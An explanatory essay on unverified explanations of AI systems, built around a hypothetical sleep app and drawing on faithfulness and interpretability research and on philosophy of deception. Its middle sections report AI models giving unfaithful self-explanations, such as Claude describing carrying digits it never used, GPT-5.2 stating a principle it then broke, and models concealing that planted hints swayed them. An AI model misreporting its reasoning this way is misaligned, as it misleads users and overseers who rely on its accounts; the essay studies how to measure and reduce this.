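# Deceptive explanations of AI systems: when, if ever, users may be told a plausible but unverified story about how a system works

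## The problem: a system that works, and a story about why

Developers of AI systems usually tell users something about how their products work. Sometimes they give an *unverified explanation*, one that fits accepted science and sounds right but that nobody has tested on the system it describes. Developers are tempted to do this because an AI system can give good results even when nobody, including the people who built it, knows how it produces them. Whether developers may ever give users such an explanation is a question for research ethics, psychology and consumer law as much as for computer science.

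Suppose a company tests its sleep app in a trial of 400 people, randomly assigned to get either the app or standard sleep advice. The app's users sleep 22 minutes longer on average. The app uses a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units whose settings come from training on data. The network takes in the user's movement, phone use and typing speed, but the makers don't know which of these inputs matter. The company needs a sentence telling users how the app works, and an employee proposes, "Our AI reads your body clock from the way you type."

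It is a good sentence because it is short, refers to something real (the body clock, the roughly 24-hour rhythm that helps set when people feel sleepy), and turns the slightly unsettling fact that the app monitors typing into a selling point. It may even be true, but nobody at the company knows whether it is.

### Why the makers do not know

With ordinary software, people rarely have to guess why it does what it does. If a programmer had written a rule such as "when typing slows after nine in the evening, suggest going to bed", anyone at the company could look it up. Nobody writes such rules for a neural network. Developers choose the data, the structure of the network and a measure of success. A training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs score well on that measure. OpenAI explains in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*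 (2025) that it designs the rules of training, but the specific behaviours emerge by themselves from a web of connections that no human can easily decipher. Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of the things they do. "You're sort of growing it," the safety researcher Alex Mallen told VandeHei and Allen (2026) in their column *Behind the Curtain*.

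These statements are about large language models. The network in a sleep app would be far smaller, and so easier to investigate. But people didn't write the rule it follows, so they would still have to study the network to learn it.

Researchers can sometimes establish how a model does a task. OpenAI trained small language models in which most of the weights were zero, so that each unit had few connections and researchers could trace them. One task was to end a string in Python code with the right closing quotation mark, single or double. The researchers isolated a handful of components that record which mark opened the string and copy it to the end. These components could still do the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the few connections between them. This is what it means to know a mechanism, and it required a specially built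 model and a very simple task.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is possible for ordinary networks. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued in a 26,000-word post that networks are more readable than specialists had believed. Cammarata's example was a unit in an older image-recognition network that responded to both cars and cats. This had looked like evidence that the network was hopelessly tangled, but Cammarata says the unit responds to a V shape that cars and cats share. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) also includes objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings are understood. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind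 also disputes Cammarata's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). On either view, the sleep company's engineers have to find the mechanism before anyone describes it to users, though they have a better chance of finding it if Cammarata is right.

The usual term for a system like this, "black box", also doesn't specify who can't understand it. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a model can be opaque to its developers, who cannot follow the computation, to scientists in the field, who do not know what scientific idea, if any, lies behind it, and to ordinary users, who have no common-sense picture of it. The colleague's sentence would give users a picture, but the engineers and sleep scientists would know no more than before.

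### Outcome evidence and mechanism claims

The 22 minutes are *outcome evidence*, evidence that a system works. The colleague's sentence is a *mechanism claim*, a statement about how the system produces its results. Outcome evidence can easily make a mechanism claim seem better supported than it is, particularly when both appear on the same screen.

The sentence implies that the network's output depends on typing, that typing carries information about the body clock, and that the network picks up this information rather than something else in the typing data. Most readers will also infer that this is why people sleep better. A sleep scientist could comment on whether typing carries information about the body clock, but the trial supports none of these four claims. If the network ignored typing and worked entirely from movement, the company would have expected much the same trial result, so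 the result barely changes the odds between the two explanations.

The trial does not even show that the AI helps, because it compared the whole app with standard advice. A notification every evening may be enough to get people to bed, in which case a fixed timetable could replace the network without anyone sleeping less. The trial would still be a good reason to use the app, but it would not support any claims about the AI.

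Evidence about outcomes varies in quality. Many makers have no trial, only a score on a standard test. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that such scores alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. The sleep company is a useful case because its evidence is unusually strong. Its product does help, so any objection to its sentence has to be an objection to the story.

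One reply is that the story then hardly matters. Afroogh and colleagues take a similar view, but they want developers to stop explaining opaque systems after the fact and have qualified experts check the systems' performance instead. They distinguish *trust*, a psychological confidence in a system, from *reliance*, a practical dependence based on consistent and checkable results. On that view, the company should publish the 22 minutes and not mention typing.

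But users can rely on a claim about the mechanism, in a way they can't rely on an average, to decide whether the system suits them and how to use it. Someone who dictates every message will conclude from the colleague's sentence that the app is useless to them, and someone else may make a point of typing in bed to give the app more data. If the network works from movement, the first person has given up a product that would have helped, and the second is losing sleep for nothing. A correct account of the mechanism would help people see where the app is likely to fail.

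### Plausibility and faithfulness

Research on explaining AI distinguishes a correct account from one that merely sounds correct. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about software that processes language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. They give the example of a system with an extra component trained on human-written explanations to produce text justifying each decision. The text will read well, but nothing in the component's construction ties it to how the system decided.

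Their most useful point for anyone approving an explanation is that people can judge only its plausibility. They cannot tell by inspection whether it is faithful, since if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Most of the checks a company would naturally run therefore cannot establish faithfulness. If everyone in the meeting agrees that the body-clock line sounds right, that shows only that it is plausible, and the same is true of a survey of users. Even the sleep scientist who signs it off can confirm only that a network *could* infer the body clock from typing.

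If users do better with an explanation than without it, that doesn't show the explanation is true either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a deliberately silly system that marks the words supposedly behind each of its answers. When the answer is right, it marks random meaningful words; when the answer is wrong, it marks random punctuation. Users soon learn to distrust answers with marked punctuation, and their decisions improve even though every explanation they saw was false. Similarly, if people who read the sleep app's body-clock line slept better than people who did not, the company would learn that the line is useful, but not whether it is true.

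Faithfulness is also different from correctness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, notes that a model can get something wrong and still come with a faithful explanation of how it went wrong. Such an explanation is useful because it lets the user spot the error. The dangerous case is a convincing explanation that leaves out what actually drove the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation in this situation "may be the worst-case scenario".

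A defender of the body-clock line might object that this standard is impossible to meet, and the objection is partly right, because every explanation simplifies and so loses some of what the system does. Jacovi and Goldberg think that strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and they propose judging faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. Researchers have not settled how to measure those degrees; *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls it an open problem. But this does little to help the company, because even an approximate explanation has to be compared with the system and found close enough, and nobody has made that comparison for the colleague's sentence.

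*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a second paper by the same two researchers (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), argues that "modeling and pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue" and rejects the view that plausibility is a harmless addition to a faithful explanation. The argument starts from the purposes for which people explain things to each other, which include teaching, checking understanding, assigning blame, justification and persuasion. Persuasion is the explainer's purpose, while a person listening to an explanation of an AI decision wants to understand how the system decided and does not want to be talked into accepting the decision, even when it is correct. An explainer that aims at plausibility is therefore pursuing a goal that its listener does not share.

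Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm with an invented review by someone who found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. A program wrongly classifies the review as negative because the word "Iran" was associated with negative reviews in its training data. But the part of the program that picks out the supporting words has learned to imitate the reasons people give, so it highlights "disappointed". The reader thinks the program made an innocent mistake and doesn't see its bias against the word "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as the difference between a mistake and a lie.

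The word "lie" fits a company better than it fits software, because a company's staff choose the wording and can know that they haven't checked a claim. The argument is weaker in what it assumes about the listener. Many people who download a sleep app want to sleep, not to understand the app, and they might welcome a little persuasion if it kept them using it. This is a serious objection, and the case for well-meant deception starts from it, but it doesn't apply to everyone. The colleague's sentence answers the question of how the app works, and some of its readers will be asking that question.

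### Why makers want a story

The first motive is to get people to use the system. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) traced people's reluctance to use medical AI partly to the feeling that an algorithm is a black box, and partly to their overestimating how well they understand human doctors' decisions. So an AI product loses customers because of a comparison that is not quite fair, and its makers can tell themselves that a simple story only corrects the unfairness. *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It*, an article by the same researchers for managers in Harvard Business Review, presents this resistance as a problem both for policymakers who want better health care and for companies selling health services. The same explanation could serve both groups, even though their interests differ.

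Sales pressure on its own can produce a lot of scientific language with little evidence to support it. *Using science to sell apps* (Larsen, Huckvale and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the app-store descriptions of 73 highly ranked mental health apps. Of these, 64% claimed the app was effective and 44% used scientific language in support. Twenty-four named specific techniques, and eight of those named at least one for which the researchers could find no evidence. Several apps offered one such method, a sound technique called "binaural beats", for depression or anxiety. Only two of the 73 descriptions gave direct evidence from the app itself.

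The survey dates from 2019, and the market changes fast. Most of the apps it covered used scientific language without a trial, which is the opposite of the sleep company's problem. But the researchers also caution that even when a technique is well supported, someone would have to look inside the app to find out whether it really uses that technique. The same is true of the sleep app, however good the science about body clocks is.

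Other motives are kinder. Users may follow the advice for longer if they think there is a reason behind it, and an app can't help people who abandon it after three nights. Developers may also want to reassure users, who may fairly wonder why a sleep app collects data on how they type. "We are not sure that it needs to" is an uncomfortable reply. The wish to reassure is also common in research on explainable AI. Afroogh and colleagues trace much of the field to a programme that DARPA, the American military's research agency, began in 2016 with users' trust as its central aim, and they list corporate marketing teams among those who have since funded explanation methods.

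The colleague who wrote the line need not be cynical and probably believes it. It may be true, no one has evidence against it, and the product helps people, so the worst outcome seems to be a user who sleeps better but is wrong about why. Expertise offers limited protection. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a study in which even experts trusted explanations too much, though nothing guaranteed that the explanations were faithful. The people who make up a story like this are the first to believe it, and they may have stopped thinking of it as a guess by the time users see it.

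### The decisions, in order

Whoever has to approve the colleague's sentence should start with what the company knows about the mechanism and what it could easily find out, because a sentence that proves true needs no justification. If the mechanism stays unknown, the approver should ask whether this particular wording would deceive the people who read it, whether it would lead them to trust the app more than it deserves, and whether a false belief about how it works would do them any good. Any benefit must be weighed against the deception. Psychologists have relevant experience here, having deceived participants in their experiments for decades and argued about it for nearly as long. The approver must also ask what users have agreed to and what the law requires of claims about how a product works. Somebody should then write a version that admits what the company does not know. The approver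 needs to compare it with the colleague's sentence before deciding whether the unverified explanation is acceptable.

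## Finding out what is known about the mechanism

The sleep company can test the sentence about typing without understanding how its network works. Engineers can change one input, keep the others fixed, and rerun the network to see whether its output changes. This might take an afternoon, since the company owns the network and can run it as often as it likes.

### Testing the sentence claim by claim

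The approver should first split the proposed text into claims that could be false independently of each other. "Our AI reads your body clock from the way you type" contains the four claims from earlier, listed in the table below. Before testing each claim, the engineers write down what they would expect to see if it were false. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) automate a very similar procedure in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper's rule that a claim deserves credit only if it could have failed the test and didn't.

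To test whether the output depends on typing, the engineers might take 200 evenings of data from real users. They would replace each evening's typing record with the same person's typing from another evening and leave the movement and phone-use records unchanged. Then they would compare the bedtimes the app suggests before and after the swap. Suppose the bedtime moves by more than ten minutes on 40 evenings and stays the same on the other 160.

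For this result to mean anything, the engineers should use real typing rather than a blank record, since the network may not have been trained on blank records and its output could change just because the input is unfamiliar. They should also choose the ten-minute threshold before they see the results. If the system's output varies from run to run, as language models' outputs often do, they need to rerun some evenings with the input unchanged, because 40 changes out of 200 are weak evidence if 35 would have happened anyway.

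An unchanged bedtime also does not prove that typing is irrelevant. People tend to type less and move less late in the evening, so when the engineers swap only the typing data, the network may still get the same information from movement. They should therefore swap the two inputs together as well as separately before ruling typing out.

Each claim then gets one of four grades. It is *tested* if it made a prediction that could have failed and the system behaved as predicted across the cases that the text covers. It is *partly supported* if it holds only in some cases, or if only part of it holds. A *conjecture* fits accepted science, but nobody has tested it on this system. A claim is *contradicted* if the system does something that the claim rules out. After the swaps, the company's sentence would look like this:

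| Claim | What would test it | What the company has | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output depends on typing | Swapping typing records | A changed bedtime on 40 of 200 evenings | Partly supported |
| Typing carries information about the body clock | Comparing users' typing with a laboratory measure of their body clocks | A scientist's opinion | Conjecture |
| The network uses this information and not something else | Checking people whose tiredness and body clock disagree, such as night-shift workers | Nothing | Conjecture |
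| This is why people sleep better | A trial of the app with and without typing data | A trial of the whole app | Conjecture |

The sentence is only as well supported as its weakest claim, so it is still a conjecture. If the bedtime had never changed, even when the engineers swapped several inputs at once, that result would have contradicted the claim about typing, and the claims that build on it would have failed too. Each grade calls for different wording, which is up to whoever drafts the honest version.

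### How Claude added 36 and 59

One shortcut is to ask a language model how it works. The answer is a *self-explanation*, the model's own account in words of how it reached its output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, its explanation described adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This explanation was plausible, since children learn that method at school, but the model had used a different one.

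The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave around 92. The other used only the final digits, relying on a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining "about 92" with "ends in 5" gives 95 without carrying a digit.

The researchers trained a more readable stand-in to imitate much of the model's computation. They did this rather than study the model's individual units because they think a single unit usually does several unrelated jobs (the view that Cammarata disputes). The stand-in has 30 million components, called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. For 36 + 59, they traced which features influenced which others in reaching the answer. They also ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99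 to see when each feature became active.

This gave them a diagram of the stand-in, which they treated as a hypothesis about Claude and tested on the original model. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, Claude answered 98. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if separate calculations produce the two digits. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model used it to work out the year of publication, 1995, in effect by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year became 1998.

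The researchers traced the conversational version of the question to check whether Claude adds differently in a conversation, which could have made the story about carrying true there. They found the same features active.

Lindsey et al. think the model's explanation of how it adds differs from the method it uses because the model learned them separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, while training on the sums themselves produced whatever internal method gave the right digits, and nothing forced the two to agree. Similarly, the colleague who wrote the body-clock line drew on what people generally say about sleep and had no access to what the network does.

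The model's statement that 6 and 9 make 15 is close to the last-digit calculation and would count as partly supported, but the evidence contradicts its claim that it carried the 1. Errors in explanations like this are easy to miss, because someone who checks only the first half will find evidence for it.

The stand-in reproduces Claude imperfectly, and the researchers can measure the gap but not interpret it. They also don't explain the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another, so they can't say why it moved where it did. They got a satisfying result for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Anthropic says a person needs a few hours to work out how the model handled a prompt of only tens of words. The addition case therefore shows that a fluent self-explanation can be false, but we can't tell from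 it how often this happens.

### Counting mentions

To find out how often, researchers go back to changing inputs, and do it many times. Suppose the sleep app also shows a short note each evening, written by a language model, on why it suggested that bedtime. Some notes mention typing and some don't. If the notes are faithful, they will mention typing on the evenings when it made a difference and leave it out on the others. The engineers already have 200 evenings with swapped typing records, so they only need to generate a note for each and count:

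| | Typing changed the bedtime | Typing did not change it |
|---|---|---|
| The note mentions typing | 30 | 90 |
| The note does not mention typing | 10 | 70 |

An older test looks only at the evenings when typing mattered. The notes mentioned it on 30 of those 40, which gives a respectable 75%. But a note that listed every input every evening would score 100% and tell the user nothing. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) therefore proposed measuring a correlation instead, and Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, simplified this into a measure called Phi-CCT. It is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts: whether the factor changed the answer, and whether the explanation mentions it. If *a* and *b* are the numbers in the upper row of the table and *c* and *d* those in the lower row, then

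φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

For the sleep app, this is (30 × 70 − 90 × 10) / √(120 × 80 × 40 × 160) ≈ 1,200 / 7,838 ≈ 0.15. A score of 1 would mean that the notes mention typing exactly when it matters, and 0 that the mentions are unrelated to its influence. The app's score is poor, though not quite worthless, since typing mattered on 25% of the evenings when the note mentioned it and on 12.5% when it didn't. A user who believed every mention would still be wrong three times out of four.

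The score, φ, depends on how often the factor matters as well as on how good the explanations are. The notes in the example mention typing on 75% of the evenings when it matters and 56% of the evenings when it doesn't. If those rates stayed the same but typing mattered on only one evening in a hundred, φ would drop to about 0.04. Siegel and colleagues ran into this with real models when they inserted random words into questions. In one set of questions, the insertions changed only 1.4% of a large model's answers. It therefore makes sense to report the two rates next to φ. Siegel and colleagues also propose a measure based only on those rates, which compares them across explanations of different lengths.

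The results were fairly encouraging. Across the 75 models tested, larger models generally gave more faithful explanations than smaller ones from the same family. But the test used everyday common-sense questions, where the true reason for an answer is usually also the one that sounds best. The paper warns that scores from such questions could overstate how faithful a model is when its real reasons are ones people would dislike.

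Phi-CCT cannot grade the colleague's sentence because the sentence is fixed text. It mentions typing every evening, so the lower row of the table is empty and the formula divides by zero. For fixed text, the company has to fall back on the direct test of influence, in which swapping the typing changed the bedtime on 20% of evenings. Even a perfect φ would not have supported the claim about the body clock, because the measure only checks whether an explanation names the right input, not what else it says about that input.

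### Using an explanation to predict the system

Another kind of test takes in the whole explanation, by asking whether it helps an observer predict what the system will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had language models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each answer. A second model, the predictor, saw the question and the answer, along with the details of a slightly different patient. It guessed what the first model would say about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, *normalized simulatability gain*, is

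gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The division is needed because predictors often guess correctly without explanations, so explanations can improve only the remaining guesses. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. A negative gain means the explanations made the guesses worse.

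Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. In most of the datasets, both cases in a pair came from real records and could differ in up to two respects, because a test that changes one thing at a time misses factors that work in combination. Five predictor models predicted the tested models' answers. Self-explanations helped for every model tested, with gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points in plain accuracy. The average gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

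They also found that between 5% and 15% of self-explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and hit the men. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight on again.

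The researchers then replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the outsiders' explanations gave most of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, they produced a gain of 31.7%, compared with 35.9% for the models' own, even though the outsiders had no access to the system's workings and were in effect guessing well. A product text can therefore help people predict a system even if its writer never investigated it.

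The July 2026 position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* doubts that tests based on changing the input suit language models. It points out that the same input can produce different outputs across runs, that removing a comma can change an answer, and that a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. The paper deliberately leaves out prediction tests, so its doubts apply only indirectly to Mayne and colleagues, who can partly answer them. They ran one model repeatedly and calculated that its randomness limited the possible gain to 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so randomness explains only a minority of the shortfall. Their conclusions also held when they varied the wording of the prompts. The worry about ignored inputs seems to me the weakest, as the position paper half admits, because an explanation that cites words the model ignored is unfaithful, and the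 test is meant to detect that. The sleep company can mostly set the other two worries aside, because its network takes in measurements rather than prompts, and a network of that kind normally gives the same output for the same input.

A more direct doubt is that the predictor may not be using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the output of smaller programs that sort texts into categories. Half of the test cases were texts the program had misclassified, so a predictor that always gave the correct category would have scored 50%. Predictors that saw only the task and the category names scored above 70% on several datasets, and explanations then added little. For a program that sorts biographies by profession, predictors did equally well with two explanation methods, although one associated "dentist"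 with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor" and the other with "Dentistry" and "teeth".

Mayne and colleagues subtract what the predictor can do unaided, so that ability doesn't account for their gains. But when the task is easy, a good explanation and a useless one can look alike, because the predictor may succeed with either. Poché and colleagues recommend including plenty of cases where the system makes mistakes, since a predictor can't get those right just by solving the problem itself. Using human predictors also helps. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people make some of the predictions to see whether language models are a fair substitute, and Mayne and colleagues describe the findings as positive.

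### Training models to explain themselves, and checking what they write

In 2026 several groups turned these measurements into training methods. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two small models for mentioning an inserted word or hint when it had changed their answer and for leaving it out when it hadn't. Phi-CCT rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a set of questions not used in training. The researchers also trained the models to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this, but when asked to explain their answers, they often still wrote that the inserted word had made no difference when it had.

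Learning to disclose random words made one model only slightly better at disclosing a hint such as a teacher's opinion, with a score of 0.18, and the other model no better. The researchers also determined which insertions were influential before training began, and the models' decisions may have shifted during training. Some of the higher score could therefore come from decisions drifting towards the old labels.

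*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trained much larger models by rewarding reasoning that let another model predict their answers. The researchers planted hints in the questions, for example that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. After training, a monitor reading a model's reasoning was 35 points better at telling whether the hint had swayed the model. On ordinary variations of the questions the improvement was 2 points, and the training did not carry over to hints that argued *against* an answer. The method discourages a model from hiding that it defers to professors, but does not discourage the deference itself. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models with a similar aim, gives the example of a model that refuses any request containing the word "bomb". An accurate explanation of this rule is useful even though the rule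 is silly, because people can then see where the model will go wrong.

A company that buys a language model to write its explanations can't rely on the supplier's faithfulness training, which may have covered quite different influences from the ones in the company's product.

The alternative is to check each explanation before anyone sees it, as Kim and colleagues' system does. A language model drafts an explanation of another AI system and splits it into claims. It tests each claim up to three times by editing the input the claim refers to and running the AI system on the edited input, then marks the claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive. It removes or rewrites refuted claims. The researchers tried this on programs trained to play Crafter, a survival game. One program sought diamonds, another hoarded items and another avoided attacking monsters. To check the claim that a program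 made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the system can remove the iron and test whether the program still makes the pickaxe.

Kim and colleagues scored explanations by deriving predictions from them and running the game to test them. With checking, 46% of the predictions came true, against 20% for the best existing method. A language model explaining the game without any special procedure scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14% of its predictions came true. The researchers also had the model reflect on its own draft without running the game, which is roughly what a team does when it rereads the body-clock line and agrees that it sounds right. In that version, 18% of the predictions came true.

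Even 46% leaves more than half of the predictions wrong, and the researchers caution that the figure is for comparing methods and is not the share of true statements in an explanation. But Crafter is a complicated game, and their checker had to handle whatever a language model wrote about it. The sleep company has only one sentence to check and three inputs, so its engineers can do the swaps by hand.

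## Deciding whether a wording deceives

After the swaps, the sentence about body clocks is still a conjecture, and the colleague who wrote it may object that publishing a conjecture isn't lying. The colleague is right by the usual definition. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional account, in which to lie is to tell someone something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. In a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied even though his statement was true. The colleague thinks the body-clock line is probably true, and so isn't lying even if the network ignores body clocks.

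Unlike lying, deceiving has to cause a false belief, and it doesn't require a statement. A person can deceive by wearing a wedding ring while unmarried, or by packing a suitcase with no plan to travel. But the traditional definition also requires the deceiver to cause the false belief on purpose, and to know or believe that it is false. The company has no view on whether the line is false, so its wording doesn't meet this definition either.

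Some philosophers think the definition is too narrow. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it turns out to be dangerous. Thomas Carson's definition covers this case: you deceive someone if you intentionally cause them to believe something false that you do not believe to be true. Seana Shiffrin goes further and counts it as lying to assert something without qualification when you have no view on whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, does not find the bridge case decisive. Computer scientists face the same problem in defining "lie". *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book about systems that explain their plans, notes that any explanation reconstructed afterwards could be called a lie, because the system never used it to decide. For simplicity, the book reserves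 "lie" for information the system knows to be false.

Carson's definition is hard for an approver to apply. Under it, whether the company deceives people about the mechanism depends on whether its guess is right, and nobody will know that when the text goes out.

### A lie, bullshit or an honest mistake

The approver could more convincingly reply that the sentence misrepresents the company's evidence. When a company states flatly how its product works, most readers will assume that somebody there knows. Nobody at this company does, as the approver's table of grades shows. Readers therefore come to believe something the company knows is false, whether or not the network reads body clocks. The philosopher Charles Fried describes asserting something as giving a warranty, an implicit promise that the statement is true. The company would be making that promise with very little evidence.

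This reply depends on what readers assume. Carson's definition of lying also requires such a promise. He considers two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate the most they will pay, each knowing that the other does the same. Neither is promising anything, so on Carson's account neither is lying. If users treated every app description as sales talk, the company could also say it had promised nothing. But it wants the body-clock line because people will believe it. The company can find out what users assume by showing the line to 50 of them and asking whether they think anyone has tested it.

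A harsher reply is that the line is bullshit. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in the 1986 essay "On Bullshit", used the word for talk by people who don't care whether what they say is true. Liars, by contrast, have to keep track of the truth in order to steer people away from it. Frankfurt's description fits an approver who sees the grade "conjecture" and publishes anyway because users like the line, but not a colleague who believes the line and would be dismayed to learn that it was wrong. Because the charge depends on who is speaking, it is more useful for judging the company than for judging its wording. It is still a serious charge. *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) cites a ranking of dishonesty by how blameworthy it is, in which bullshit is worse than half-truths and withholding information, and only lies are worse.

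The colleague's defence is that the line, if false, is an honest mistake. That defence works for someone who believes a claim on reasonable grounds. Before the tests, the colleague knew that the network took in typing, and a sleep scientist had agreed that typing could reveal the body clock. Those are reasons to think the line might be true, but it is worded as a fact. How reasonable it is to use the line unchecked also depends on how easy it is to check, and the first check took an afternoon. Nobody who has seen the grades can claim an honest mistake, and the company can't preserve the excuse by withholding the engineers' results from whoever writes the text. Even a good excuse only clears the colleague of blame, and the user who dictates every message still gives up an app that would have helped.

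The question of evidence matters most for the approver because it is the only one of these arguments that the approver can settle without knowing the true mechanism or the colleague's state of mind.

### Misleading truths and omissions

Companies can avoid making an unsupported claim and still leave readers believing it. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she went out with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. The sleep company could do the same by writing, "Your body clock helps set when you feel sleepy. Our AI looks at the way you type." Both sentences are true, but together they will lead most readers to conclude that the app reads body clocks.

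Omission is harder to judge. On the traditional definition, nobody can lie by staying silent, because a lie needs a statement, but philosophers disagree about whether silence can deceive. Some count it as deception to stop people from learning something true, while others reply that this only keeps them ignorant, which is different from being mistaken. If the company says nothing about how the app works, a reader who had no opinion stays ignorant, but if it mentions typing and leaves out the other two inputs, the reader may end up mistaken.

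Experimental economists have had to decide where to draw this line, because their journals generally reject studies that deceive participants. Charness, Samek and van de Ven (2021), in *What is considered deception in experimental economics?*, emailed 1,554 researchers in the field and analysed replies from 756. They also surveyed 445 students from the participant pools of three university laboratories. Without defining deception, they asked both groups to rate seven practices from 1 (not deceptive at all) to 7 (extremely deceptive). The average ratings were:

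| Practice | Researchers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Using people's answers later in a way the experimenter has not revealed | 3.18 | 3.72 |
| Promising random partners each round, but drawing them only from a subgroup | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| Not telling people that they are in an experiment | 3.23 | 4.53 |
| Quoting the average of "a sample" without mentioning that it is unrepresentative | 3.76 | 3.86 |
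| Announcing ten rounds, then adding ten more | 3.88 | 4.18 |
| Using the word "random" for odds of 75 to 25 and relying on people to assume 50–50 | 4.78 | 4.30 |
| Not revealing that some players are actors or programs following a script | 5.33 | 4.20 |

Of these practices, the use of the word "random" is most like the pair of true sentences about typing, and researchers rated it much more deceptive than most of the others. It also got their lowest score, 3.70, when they rated how appropriate each practice would be if a question was important and there was no other good way to answer it. But they thought the most deceptive practice was not telling participants about actors. This doesn't fit the view, which Charness and colleagues quote from several economists, that giving people wrong information is deception and withholding information is not. A more likely explanation is that people who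 aren't told about actors will assume they are playing against other participants, and so have a false belief about what they are responding to.

Individual ratings varied a lot around the averages, and students were more bothered than researchers by not knowing that they were in an experiment. Nobody in the survey rated a description of how a product works, so the results apply to the sleep company only by analogy. They do suggest that a company can't assume a wording is acceptable just because every word is accurate.

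### When a simplification becomes a falsehood

Every short description leaves things out, and science does this too. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth, and its theories often contain deliberate distortions called idealizations. Idealized scientific models misrepresent what they describe but can still help people understand it. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* argues that explanation methods such as LIME, which uses a simple model to approximate a complicated one, work in much the same way.

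A simplification becomes a falsehood when a user who relied on it would wrongly predict the system's behaviour in a case the description covers. Ignoring air resistance, for example, gives a good prediction of how a hammer falls but a bad one for a feather. "Our AI works from your movement, phone use and typing" leaves out almost everything about the network, but may not lead anyone to a wrong prediction. A user who believed "Our AI works from the way you type" would expect a different evening of typing to produce a different bedtime, but in the engineers' test the bedtime stayed the same on 160 of 200 evenings.

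This test is easier to meet than full accuracy, which is an advantage. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a dilemma between explanations that are faithful to the model but unusable, and friendly stories only loosely connected to what the model did. A company doesn't have to choose the story, because people can predict a system's behaviour from a plain sentence without technical detail, provided the sentence is accurate about the things that matter.

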